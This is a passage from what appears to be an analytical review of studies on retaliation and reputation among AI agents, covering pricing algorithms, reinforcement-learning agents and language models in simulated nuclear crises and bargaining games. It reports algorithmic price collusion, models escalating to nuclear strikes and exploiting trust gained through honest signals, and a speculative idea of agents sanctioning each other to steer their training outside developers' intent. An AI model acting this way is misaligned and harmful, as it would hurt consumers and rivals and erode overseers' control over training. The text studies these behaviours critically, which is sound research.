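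This provides a baseline for studies of AI agents. Two agents could make a similar error if each recorded its own losses in full but knew only part of the losses it had caused the other. The distributor's agent might count the bad rating and the unpaid invoice as its own losses, but only the 150 dollars still in dispute as the other side's. Their responses would then escalate even in a private channel, and even if neither expected to meet another agent again. Any additional escalation caused by an audience is better evidence of a concern for reputation. As with the disputed counts of killings in Montenegro, an agreed account of the losses should correct the error.

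Brown's and Johnson's experiments come closest to measuring what an audience adds, because they varied who the observers were or what they thought while keeping the dispute the same. Field studies can't establish cause this directly. But the people in these experiments were mostly strangers who met for about an hour, with no earlier killings to count and no relatives to shame them. Benard and colleagues paid everyone the same 15 dollars, though the players believed that their points would affect their pay. When stakes are low, people lose little by retaliating out of pride, so these games may exaggerate how readily they do it. The games' short length probably has the opposite effect, because a reputation that lasts an hour is worth little. With AI agents, experimenters can remove at least the time limit by running the same agents through thousands of disputes and letting them remember every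 one.

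## Agents trained by reward

The people in these experiments had all learned from others what counts as an insult, so their behavior can't show whether someone would learn to retaliate from payoffs alone. Simple reinforcement-learning agents allow a cleaner test because they begin by acting more or less at random, with no language or notion of honor, and come to repeat whatever brought the most reward. If they start to retaliate, they must have learned it from the rewards.

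### How Q-learning works

Many of these experiments use Q-learning, a method that dates from 1989. The agent keeps a table with a row for each situation it can be in, called a state, and a column for each action it can take. Each cell holds a score, Q, which estimates the total reward the agent will eventually earn from taking that action in that state. The agent usually takes the action with the highest score, but sometimes it tries one at random. After each step, it corrects one cell:

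new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [reward + d × highest Q in the next state]

Here s is the state, a is the action and d is the discount factor, as before. The learning rate α is the weight the agent gives to its latest experience.

Suppose a seller's competitor has just cut its price, and the seller gives "hold the price" and "cut the price" the same score of 5. The seller tries a cut, earns 0.25, and reaches a state where its best action has a score of 6. If α is 0.15 and d is 0.95, the score for cutting becomes 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.25 + 0.95 × 6), or about 5.14. The seller will now usually respond to a price cut by cutting its own price, although it has no information about its competitor's motives.

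An agent could learn in the same way to make a reprisal that lowers its immediate reward, if the later gains were large enough to meet the cost condition for retaliation. But it updates only one cell of its table at a time, so it must try the reprisal many times before the reprisal's score reflects a benefit that arrives several periods later.

### A price war between two algorithms

The clearest early case of apparent retaliation comes from economics. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments in which two Q-learning algorithms set prices for competing products in a simulated market. Each chose among 15 prices, from just below the competitive level of about 1.47 to just above the monopoly level of about 1.93. Each based its choice only on the two prices from the previous period, which gave 225 possible states.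 The algorithms could not communicate, and nobody instructed them to cooperate. In the main experiment, fewer than 2 percent of their choices were still random after a million periods. A session ended when neither algorithm had changed its preferred price in any state for 100,000 periods.

Over 1,000 sessions, the algorithms earned on average 85 percent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. If both had been charging 1.78, the other responded by cutting its price by about 13 percent, to roughly 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases and reduced the first algorithm's discounted profits by 3 to 4 percent on average.

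The response was about the same size whether the first algorithm had cut its price to 1.43 or only to 1.74. Under the study's demand formula, the smaller cut costs the other firm about 7 percent of one period's profit, while the first period of the price war costs it about 21 percent. This resembles one sign of honor-like escalation, a response that harms the responder more than the injury did. But the response also limits the firm's loss. The first algorithm lowers its price in that period too, so a firm that held its price at 1.78 would have lost even more.

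The algorithms' behavior also depended on how much they valued future profit, as deterrence theory predicts. When Calvano and colleagues lowered d from 0.95 to 0.35, which reduces the multiplier d/(1 − d) in the cost condition from 19 to about 0.5, the algorithms' share of the cartel profit fell to 16 percent. Algorithms with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish anyone, also priced almost competitively. With three firms, the price wars tended to be longer and harsher, but the third firm was another competitor rather than an audience.

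### Does the price war deter anyone?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, found the same pattern but disputed its interpretation. They trained 1,024 pairs of algorithms in the same market, stopped the learning, and again forced one algorithm to cut its price. The other algorithm lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and prices returned to their earlier path in 1,006. A one-period cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs.

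They then forced one algorithm to raise its price, which benefits its competitor. In 960 pairs, the competitor still started the same kind of price war. The economists Epivent and Lambin had already reported this response in the same market.

This happens because, once learning stops, the tables determine each period's prices entirely from the last period's. In 914 pairs, every possible starting point led to the same long-run prices, so any disturbance ended in the same way, whatever its cause. Calvano and colleagues had found this in 92 percent of their sessions and took it as evidence that the algorithms had learned to restart cooperation. They also pointed out that after a small cut both prices fell further before recovering, which is not obviously what would happen if the system were drifting back to rest. This is a fair argument against the simplest mechanical explanation. But prices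 also fall below their usual level after a price rise, so the drop is hard to interpret as punishment for undercutting.

Trained pairs returned to their earlier prices 99 percent of the time, while pairs with random tables did so only 70 percent of the time and took almost three times as long. But the trained algorithms' price wars would not have deterred a competitor that planned ahead. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated that the best possible plan against each algorithm would raise the competitor's profits by 17.5 percent on average. In five pairs trained until their strategies stabilized, as in the original study, the gain was still 10.4 percent. The algorithms had never tried these plans. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) supports this explanation by showing theoretically that, under certain conditions, prices can lock in above the competitive level once experimentation ends.

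The algorithms also failed to respond to a real threat. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched them with a program that cooperated until an opponent undercut it and then charged the competitive price forever. Within four periods, 77 percent of the algorithms had undercut it. An agent can't earn a reputation for resolve by retaliating if the other agents ignore retaliation.

The results with new partners matter more, because a reputation is valuable only if it affects dealings with others. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired algorithms from different training runs, the markup over the competitive price fell by 80 percent. Calvano and colleagues had earlier found a similar drop, followed by a partial recovery as the new partners learned about each other. Each algorithm had adapted to one partner and had not learned to punish undercutting in general.

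More capable algorithms may behave differently. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that there is no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in real pricing. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) studied a newer method that can choose any price within a range. It could reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods, whereas the older algorithms typically needed hundreds of thousands. In 36 percent of simulations, learned punishments made a one-period price cut unprofitable. In the rest, a cut would typically have gained the algorithm only hundredths of a percent. Retaliation therefore seems learnable but often unnecessary for high prices. The 36 percent may overstate real deterrence, because a plan lasting several periods could be profitable even where a one-period cut is not.

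*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes an algorithm that learned a clearer punishment rule, which was to punish a deviation for exactly one period and then cooperate again. Language models can also collude, as Anthropic has found among Claude agents, but they have already learned about cartels before they enter a market.

### Learning tit-for-tat

Other researchers used the prisoner's dilemma. Its best-known retaliatory strategy is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi trained selfish Q-learning agents on a version in which two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one cooperates, it earns nothing and the defector earns 4. Agents that met at random learned to defect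 every time.

The outcome changed when agents could see one another's latest move and choose a partner. At first they chose badly, and almost all of them defected. After about 2,500 training episodes, they had learned to pick cooperators and exploit them. But cooperators received more invitations, which gave them more chances to gain reward. From about 5,000 episodes, agents began to defect against partners who had defected before, which made exploitation less rewarding. By 15,000 episodes, most agents cooperated, and most used something close to tit-for-tat.

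Retaliation required almost no sacrifice in this game, because an agent facing a defector earned 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. But it could damage the agent's reputation. The record showed only an agent's latest move, not the reason for it, so agents choosing their next partners could not tell an agent that had punished a defector from any other defector. Agents learned to retaliate even though the agents observing them rewarded cooperation.

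In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues obtained tit-for-tat without partner choice, using Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA). A LOLA learner estimates how its own behavior will change what its opponent learns next, instead of treating the opponent's behavior as fixed, as ordinary learners do. Two LOLA learners settled on tit-for-tat in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, whereas ordinary learners ended up defecting. Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* remarks that methods of this kind produce cooperation surprisingly often. Agents trained this way use retaliation to teach their opponents, which is close to how a reputation for resolve is supposed to work. An agent that can teach others to cooperate could presumably also teach them to give way, if the game rewarded that instead.

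In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019), Eccles, Hughes and colleagues gave some agents, called imitators, a motive to reciprocate. An imitator lost reward in proportion to the square of the difference between its own "niceness" and another agent's, where niceness measures how much an agent's actions benefit others. Selfish agents behaved better when they trained alongside imitators and went back to free-riding when the researchers removed the imitators. An imitator lost as much reward for being too harsh as for being too kind, so its reward favored matching the other agent's niceness. Honor-like escalation would require a reward that favored responding more harshly than the other agent had acted.

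In October 2026, Wolfe and Plotkin followed a population of 2,500 learning agents in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*. Each agent cooperates with probability p after its partner has cooperated and with probability q after its partner has defected, so q measures forgiveness. Every agent repeatedly adjusts both probabilities in the direction that most increases its average payoff against the whole population.

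If cooperating costs c and gives the partner a benefit b, cooperating more often pays only when:

p − q > c/b

In this formula, p and q describe the partner's behavior. Suppose that b is 1, c is 0.5, and the partner cooperates 90 percent of the time after the agent cooperates and 20 percent of the time after the agent defects. Each additional act of cooperation then loses the agent 0.5 and gains it 0.7, so it is worthwhile. The agent gains nothing in return for cooperating with a partner that always forgives or never cooperates.

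The agents began with random strategies, so on average they responded the same way to cooperation and defection. In every simulation, the agents soon stopped forgiving. If they all learned at the same rate, the population ended in permanent defection. If their rates varied, enough slow learners were still returning cooperation when forgiveness disappeared that cooperation became rewarding again. The population then moved to a generous strategy that forgives about half of all defections.

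Wolfe and Plotkin's agents therefore became unforgiving before they became generous. A developer who stopped a similar training process too early could end up with agents that never forgive. But their agents respond only to how a partner has treated them and know nothing about how that partner has treated others, so the simulation cannot show what effect an audience would have.

Training by reward can also undo a language model's cooperative habits. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found that initially cooperative models drifted toward defection when trained on social dilemmas with standard reinforcement learning. Post-training seems to make language models calmer in disputes, but further training in a competitive market may reverse that effect.

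### When punishing is expensive

Retaliation in these prisoner's dilemmas brought an immediate gain or a small loss, but protecting a reputation for resolve can require a much larger loss. In *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) examined punishment on a grid of 10,000 Q-learning agents. In each round, every cooperator had a 20 percent chance of punishing all its defecting neighbors, and each punishment reduced the cooperator's own payoff.

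About 47 percent of agents cooperated when there was no punishment. When each punishment reduced the punishing cooperator's payoff by 0.4, cooperation almost disappeared if the defector lost 0.62 but reached a high level if the defector lost 0.63. Below this threshold, agents learned to defect because only cooperators lost payoff by punishing, so there was less cooperation than without punishment.

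The design exaggerates the problem because any agent that cooperated sometimes had to punish. The result still supports the concern that training may eliminate retaliation that lowers an agent's own reward before it deters anyone. It also suggests that retaliation could spread suddenly if it became slightly more effective, so a developer might see no warning in the agents' earlier behavior.

### A reward for good standing

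Unlike these agents, those in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) were rewarded for their reputation itself. They played Clean Up, a simple video game in which five players collect apples for one point each. Apples grow more slowly as a nearby river fills with pollution. Any player can leave the orchard to clean the river, but cleaning earns no points directly.

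McKee and colleagues subtracted two penalties from each agent's ordinary reward. An agent lost between 2.4 and 3.0 points for each unit its cleaning fell below the group average. This penalty represented a dislike of having a worse reputation than its peers. The agent lost between 0.16 and 0.20 points for each unit above the average, which represented a dislike of being taken advantage of. An agent might therefore lose 27 points for cleaning ten units less than the average, but only 1.8 for cleaning ten units more.

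The researchers compared groups whose members could tell one another apart with groups whose members were largely anonymous. Identifiable agents cleaned more, took turns at the river instead of dividing it into territories, and earned more as a group. Groups drawn from 120 human participants changed in the same ways, which suggests that the model captured part of how human reputation works.

Players in this experiment earned standing only by contributing. They could also fine one another, which took 4 points from the issuer and 40 from the target, but issuing a fine did not improve a player's standing. The result therefore shows that a concern for standing can make agents more cooperative when cooperation earns it, but not what the same concern would do if agents earned standing by retaliating.

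None of these experiments rewards a reputation for resolve. Giving agents points for toughness would prove little, because they would learn to do whatever earned points. A better test would leave the reward unchanged and let other agents decide whom to exploit after seeing how each had responded to earlier injuries. Anastassacos and colleagues' design could be modified slightly so that agents choose whom to take from instead of whom to work with. If retaliating reduced an agent's own reward, agents that learned to retaliate more when others could see the record would be protecting a reputation for resolve. Giving half the groups an anonymous record would show how much of the retaliation depended on being identifiable.

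### Agents that shape one another's training

Agents that train together affect each other's rewards, and so what each one learns. In a November 2026 post, *Social Sanction Gaming gives Multi-Agent AIs Powerful Control over their Reinforcement*, Khoriaty and Riché consider what might happen if agents did this deliberately. They describe the idea as conceptual and speculative.

If several agents attempt tasks in the same training environment, one could help the others when it likes their behavior and obstruct them when it doesn't. The attempts it helped would succeed more often, so training would reinforce the behavior it prefers. Khoriaty and Riché think this could happen in planned joint training, or if agents in separate training episodes found an unauthorized way to interact. They add that, depending on how developers set up the rewards, sanctioning others might hardly reduce an agent's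 own reward. Training would then do little to discourage the sanctioning.

Suppose the café agent trained alongside the suppliers' agents and obstructed any that had short-changed it. Ordinary deterrence would change what the suppliers' agents expected the café agent to do, whereas sanctions during training could change their dispositions, so that later versions gave way even without a record of past disputes. The café agent might also not suffer the loss that discouraged punishment in Zhao and colleagues' simulation.

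An agent would face practical obstacles in using sanctions to influence training. It would have to recognize the behavior it wanted to discourage and respond consistently, because a few scattered reprisals would have little effect over thousands of attempts. If the agents were copies of one model, training would change the sanctioning agent along with its targets. But agents may well misuse a power to punish without any plan to influence training. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, found that language-model agents exploited a simple norm-enforcement system to gain an advantage over their competitors.

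## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Unlike the simple learners in the previous section, language models have picked up human ideas about threats, honor and deterrence, and they may apply those ideas in a conflict even if they were never rewarded for doing so. Researchers have mainly looked for this in simulated military crises, where models play national leaders and choose among concessions, pressure and war.

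An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Some of the reasons they gave concerned deterrence or the advantage of striking first. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out. A language model also generated the consequences of each action, which may have contributed to the escalation. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, lists "escalation-through-adjudication" among five failures of wargames that rely on language models. The five models tested in 2024 are long out of date.

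### A tournament between three models

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, used fixed rules to decide the consequences instead. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One state, Alpha, had better technology and more nuclear weapons, while the other, Beta, had a much larger army.

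On every turn, each player assessed its rival, forecast the rival's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. The signal stated what the player intended to do, but the action could differ. The thirty possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. The players saw only descriptions of the actions, but the program gave each one a number between −95 and 1,000. Nuclear threats began at 125 and the use of nuclear weapons at 450.

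Both players moved at the same time, and each saw its rival's signal only on the following turn, next to the action the rival took. Signals therefore served more as a record of honesty than as warnings. The players could see the last five pairs of signals and actions. If a nuclear-level action went far beyond the signal, a note of the betrayal stayed in view for longer, losing about 15 percent of its weight each turn.

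The program also caused accidents. Whenever a player took a nuclear-level action, even if it only announced that it was considering nuclear weapons, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing the action with one up to three steps more severe. The player learned that this was an accident, but its rival saw only the result.

The rules rewarded escalation. The player that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a lead of five points won the game outright. Threats to destroy cities had their full effect on territory only after one side had used a nuclear weapon. A player could therefore gain from using a nuclear weapon even if it was not trying to protect its reputation.

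### How the players managed their reputations

Payne (2026) writes in *Shall we play a game?*, a shorter account of the tournament, that all three models "actively cultivate reputations, then exploit them". Claude is the main example. Its mild actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time, but its actions in the middle of the scale, between 200 and 500, exceeded its signals 70 percent of the time. Payne sees this as a strategy of earning trust when little is at stake and abusing it when more is. However, some of the contrast would arise without any strategy, because an action pushed above its signal is more likely to end up in the severe range, and the program's accidents only pushed actions upward.

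Eight of the thirty available actions were concessions, and no model chose any of them in about 650 decisions. The mildest action the models chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times. Payne suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to capitulate, or that they treat any concession as a disaster for their reputation. Treating concessions that way would be one sign of honor-like escalation.

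The scoring rules could explain the refusal to concede more simply. A player that conceded lost ground unless its rival also conceded, and it could not negotiate a settlement, because a game ended only when one side surrendered or took a decisive lead, when both destroyed each other, or when time ran out. Even a player that did not care about its reputation had little reason to concede. In the coffee dispute, by contrast, the café agent refuses $250 that it could have kept. An experimenter would have to offer a model terms worth accepting to test whether it refuses to concede in order to protect its reputation.

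Threats seldom made opponents back down. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of 268 nuclear-level actions, which included announcements as well as attacks. For nuclear attacks alone, Payne's main text gives a rate of 18 percent, but an appendix table lists 4 cases out of 28, or 14 percent. De-escalating meant using less force, since no side ever gave anything up. Payne takes these rates as evidence that nuclear threats provoke more often than they deter. But the paper gives no rate for turns after conventional attacks. If opponents de-escalated after only 10 percent of those attacks, nuclear threats would have been fairly effective by comparison.

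The clearest evidence that the players were concerned about their reputation for resolve is what they wrote before acting. In the game between two copies of Claude, one player acknowledged that both sides were in a dangerous spiral, but wrote that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve". It then chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes. In another game, Gemini responded to a nuclear test by Claude by writing that anything weaker than a direct nuclear threat would signal that Claude's brinkmanship was working. Claude referred to credibility an average of 9.2 times per game, compared with 6.8 for Gemini and 4.1 for GPT-5.2.

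Players also thought about their reputations after accidents, which occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The instructions prompted them to consider telling the rival that an escalation had been unintended, but none ever did. After one accident, GPT-5.2 noted that its rival might now believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably, and saw this as an opportunity. It was playing Alpha, whose leader Payne had described as cautious, so it was not simply repeating its role. Rivals took accidents as evidence of the player's character. The players had an opportunity to prevent a reprisal by explaining an accident, like a dying Montenegrin who explained his wound to his family, although a rival might not have believed them.

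The accidents also make the headline results look worse. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a forum post about the study, objects that accidents could only raise the level of violence and that the totals for each model include them. Of the three players that reached full-scale nuclear war, only Gemini chose it. The other two were both GPT-5.2, which chose less severe actions that the program escalated by accident. The post also questions the figure newspapers repeated most, that 95 percent of games involved tactical nuclear weapons, because it counts any game in which either side used one at least once. No model chose such an attack, or anything more severe, in more than 11 percent of its actions.

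### The credibility trap

Deterrence theory suggests that two sides who believe each other's threats will leave each other alone. Based on the three games in which a model played itself, Payne argues that credibility can also have the opposite effect.

| Players | Credibility of both sides | First nuclear step | Length | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns | A rising power challenges a declining one; no deadline |
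| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns | A dispute in front of allies; no deadline |
| Gemini and Gemini | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns | A scenario with a deadline |

The two Claude players believed each other's threats and responded by escalating faster, until one won on turn 7. Payne calls this a "credibility trap". The explanation is plausible, because a player that is sure its rival will carry out a threat may act first. Two sides that are both protecting a reputation for resolve may also keep fighting, as in Kreps and Wilson's second model.

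But the other games do not fit this explanation well. The GPT-5.2 players also found each other credible, yet they played all 40 turns and never went further than announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. The Gemini players distrusted each other and still finished in 9 turns. Both the shortest game and the longest were therefore between players who found each other credible. A simpler explanation is that each model behaved as it usually did, since Claude and Gemini escalated against most opponents, while GPT-5.2 rarely escalated without a deadline.

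Payne partly allows for this by adding that the effect of credibility depends on what each side is credibly committed to doing. The GPT-5.2 players were credibly restrained toward each other, while the Claude players were credibly willing to fight each other. On that reading, credibility only strengthens whatever reputation a player already has. This is sensible, but it no longer means that credibility itself speeds up conflict.

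One game per pairing would be too little evidence even if all the games had agreed. The three games used different scenarios, so the scenario could explain any difference between them. Chance also played a large part. If two players each take four nuclear-level actions, and each action carries a 10 percent risk of an accident, there is a 57 percent chance of at least one accident. The timing of nuclear use is also uncertain. Payne writes that the Claude players reached it on turn 4, but on turn 5 one of them still described both sides as only in "nuclear signaling territory". A proper test would require dozens of games with one model in one scenario, varying only the record of honesty that each player sees.

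### The price of restraint

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models. In half of its open-ended games, it never went beyond moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. Over the whole tournament, it made 241 conditional threats, compared with Claude's 34, and often failed to act on them. Its opponents still rated it as highly credible because it usually did what it had announced, but what it announced was usually mild, and it did not gain a reputation for resolve. Claude wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated retreats undermined its threats, and escalated. GPT-5.2 wrote that its rival might be "interpreting restraint as weakness", but did not change course.

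Payne concludes that opponents bullied GPT-5.2 because they expected it not to respond. That may be true, but under the scoring rule, a player that repeatedly chose a full conventional assault while its rival moved nuclear weapons forward would lose territory every turn, even if the rival had no memory. To measure the effect of GPT-5.2's reputation, an experimenter could hide its record from some of its opponents and see whether they escalated less.

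GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. The median of its highest action per game rose from 175 to 900. It won six of its eight games with a deadline, and used nuclear weapons in all of them. In one game, all the disputed mineral rights would go to whoever held more territory after turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind when that turn came. It called nuclear use extremely dangerous but reasoned that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", so it attacked, and it won the game.

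A desire to appear resolute does not explain this escalation well. The chain store becomes more likely to give in as the end of its game approaches, whereas GPT-5.2 became more aggressive. Its stated reason was that it would lose the game, not that others would think it weak. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* also found that known endings led to war, so a fixed end may make models aggressive whether or not they have a reputation to protect.

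Payne suspects that the restraint came from training on people's ratings of the model's answers, which would reward the model for avoiding anything that looks harmful. Confirming this would require access to OpenAI's training records. If he is right, the training gave the model a high threshold for violence but did not rule violence out. Even at its most extreme, GPT-5.2 tried to limit its strikes to military targets. A developer who tested only open-ended disputes could still wrongly conclude that such a model is reliably peaceful.

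GPT-5.2's rivals made the same mistake. In another game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and then launched a campaign of nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into full-scale war. Gemini had just predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's record of doing less than it announced. Payne describes GPT-5.2 as exploiting a reputation for restraint but admits that this may not have been deliberate. Either way, the record misled Gemini because GPT-5.2 had built it while the deadline was still far off.

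### An audience written into the instructions

The players' remarks about what rivals elsewhere would conclude are weaker evidence for honor-like escalation than they seem, because the instructions, which the paper prints in full, contain much of the same reasoning. In the alliance scenario, Payne told the players that three allies were watching, that four other partners were deciding which side to join, and that appearing weak would "trigger a cascade of defections". In the scenarios about rising and declining powers, Payne told the declining power that backing down would lead to challenges around the world.

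The descriptions of the leaders added to this in every game. Alpha's leader was image-conscious, worried about appearing weak, and cared most about credibility. Beta's leader decided by intuition "with bravado" and had staked his reputation on challenging the established order. Each side also received an intelligence report on the other, and the one given to Beta described Alpha's leader as obsessed with credibility and image.

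The players sometimes repeated these instructions almost word for word. In one scenario, the players read that "regional and global powers are watching this confrontation as a definitive test". By turn 3, Claude was writing that it could not appear weak with "regional and global powers watching this confrontation as a test". Gemini, playing Beta's leader, wrote that its reputation was "built on challenging the established order". A person given the same briefing might have written the same things, so these remarks are at least as much evidence that the models were following a role as that they cared about their reputation.

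Payne anticipated part of this objection, arguing that a familiar historical setting lets models use what they know, that each model played both sides, and that the three models behaved very differently with identical instructions. The last argument is the strongest, since it shows that the instructions did not determine how far a player would escalate. But it doesn't show where the concern for reputation came from, because every player in every game had instructions that stressed reputation.

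Every condition included an audience, but its prominence varied between scenarios, which allows a rough comparison. The table shows GPT-5.2's most escalatory actions, including those that accidents made more severe.

| Scenario | Deadline | Audience in the scenario text | GPT-5.2's highest action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance | None | Allies and undecided partners | 125–250 |
| Rising and declining powers | None | Other powers around the world | 175–450 |
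| Mineral rights | 15 turns | None | 450–725 |
| Standoff over a territory | 12 turns | Alliances that a defeat would weaken | 850–950 |
| Survival of the regime | 20 turns | None | 725–1,000 |
| Fear of a first strike | 15 turns | None | 950–1,000 |

GPT-5.2 acted least violently in the games whose text gave the most space to onlookers. For the other two models, the audience seems to have made little difference. Claude's average action was 187 in the open-ended games, all of which mentioned onlookers, and 198 in the games with deadlines, most of which did not. Gemini's averages were 183 and 180. If the players had been protecting a reputation before an audience, the open-ended games should have been more violent. But the deadlines may have increased violence enough to hide an effect of the audience, so the comparison neither supports nor refutes the hypothesis.

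The allies and rivals in the scenarios also existed only in the text and never acted, and no game affected the next one, so a player could gain nothing by impressing them. Only its opponent could observe its moves and respond. A model that escalates to impress imaginary allies is following its instructions, not calculating the benefits of deterrence as the chain store does. A commercial purchasing agent told to be firm because other suppliers are watching might escalate a dispute over a coffee order in the same way, even if no other supplier sees the messages.

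An experimenter could test this by running the standoff again and telling half the players that nobody outside the two governments would ever hear of it. The leaders' descriptions would leave out prestige and credibility. If the players who were promised secrecy accepted terms that players refused in public, the audience probably caused the refusals.

### Where does the escalation come from?

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who both study nuclear wargames, argue that treating games between language models as wargames is a category error. Governments use wargames to study how people decide under pressure, and a game without people yields data only about models. Panda and Reddie acknowledge that the tournament is useful for studying the models. Their objection therefore does little to weaken the study as evidence about AI agents, but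 it is a good reason not to draw conclusions about human leaders.

Panda and Reddie suggest that the models escalate because of the texts they learned from. Classic works on nuclear strategy focus on threats, commitment and resolve, and little has been written about how to end a nuclear war or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on others believing it, while their private doubts rarely reach the training data. On this view, a model has learned from writing that gives unusual weight to appearing resolute, and will tend to treat concessions as dangerous whenever a situation resembles a strategic contest. Panda and Reddie acknowledge that this reasoning is uncertain. It also doesn't explain why GPT-5.2, which presumably learned from many of the same texts, held back until it faced a deadline.

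League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, replied in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* with their own game, in which two nuclear powers had a long-standing border dispute. When the players set their own goals, they avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. When the analysts gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war, without demonstrations. The players used nuclear weapons only when one side had an explicit goal to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

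This suggests that the goal caused the escalation, since the models' training presumably did not change between games. It also weakens the case that models are generally unwilling to back down. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and did not name the models. Their players could also describe any move, whereas those in the tournament chose from a menu. The analysts acknowledge they don't know which difference mattered.

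They also warn that models may recite history instead of reasoning about the situation at hand. In their Napoleonic games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened before. The two states in the tournament resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, so the models playing them may also have been reciting history. Payne anticipates this objection and argues that a recital of the Cold War would have ended without nuclear war. The Cold War did end that way, but strategic writing about it often describes nuclear war.

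Other simulations have produced milder results. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* reports games in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and hard bargaining. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that every game in the tournament was in English, and raises the question of whether prompts in a language with different cultural associations, such as Japanese, could strengthen restraint. If they did, this would support the view that training texts are partly responsible.

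Nobody appears to have repeated the tournament with newer models, although all three original models have successors. The most recent work, Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), published in December with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, instead examines how current models answer questions about nuclear policy. Such answers can show a model's general inclinations, but not how it treats a rival whose conduct it has observed for twenty turns.

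League and Dawson propose a more informative experiment. It would use one version of one model in one scenario, and vary whether players choose from a menu and whether they receive a goal. They estimate it would take a few hundred runs. Running each condition with both a public and a secret version of the crisis would double the number of conditions and directly test whether an audience makes the players fight harder.

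## Language models in bargaining and repeated games

In the nuclear tournament, it was hard to separate a model's own concern for reputation from that of the image-conscious leader it had to play. Simpler games reduce this problem. An experimenter can leave out the leader role, give the model a few actions with known payoffs, and repeat the game hundreds of times with one detail changed.

An ideal experiment would harm a model, let it retaliate in a way that lowers its own payoff, and vary only whether its later partners will find out if it retaliated. Researchers do not seem to have run exactly this test, but several have run parts of it.

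### Punishing in front of a future partner

Cross and colleagues repeated the trust experiment by Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues with agents built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. An agent that had watched a player refuse to share $10 could punish that player by paying $2 to take away $6. The researchers told some agents beforehand that their next partner, who would decide how much money to entrust to them, would know whether they had punished the player. They told others that the decision would stay private.

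The agents punished 64.8 percent of the time when the partner would know and 48.9 percent of the time when the partner would not. The difference is too large to be chance. It suggests that about a quarter of the punishment in the first case occurred because the partner would know about it.

Partners did reward punishment, entrusting about 50 percent of their money to punishers and 41 percent to non-punishers. If a partner had $10, the extra 90 cents became $2.70 after the experimenter tripled it. A typical punisher returned 55 percent of what it received, so it kept about $1.20 of this, less than the $2 it had spent. With two such partners, it would have made a profit. Similarly, refusing the credit was worthwhile for the café agent only if enough other suppliers saw the refusal.

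But these agents could earn only a reputation for cooperation. The selfish player had harmed someone other than the agent and could not retaliate. The new partner was deciding whether to trust the agent, not whether to cheat it. An agent that punishes in public to seem fair might still accept a small loss of its own without complaint.

The result also depended on how Cross and colleagues built the agents. Without assigned personalities, every agent punished, so an audience could not increase punishment. The researchers therefore gave the agents varied backgrounds and had them describe their approach to fairness before deciding. Similarly, the partners trusted punishers more only when instructed to consider what kind of person they were dealing with. The experiment is good evidence that GPT-4o can imitate people who care about an audience, but weaker evidence about how a purchasing agent would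 behave without such instructions.

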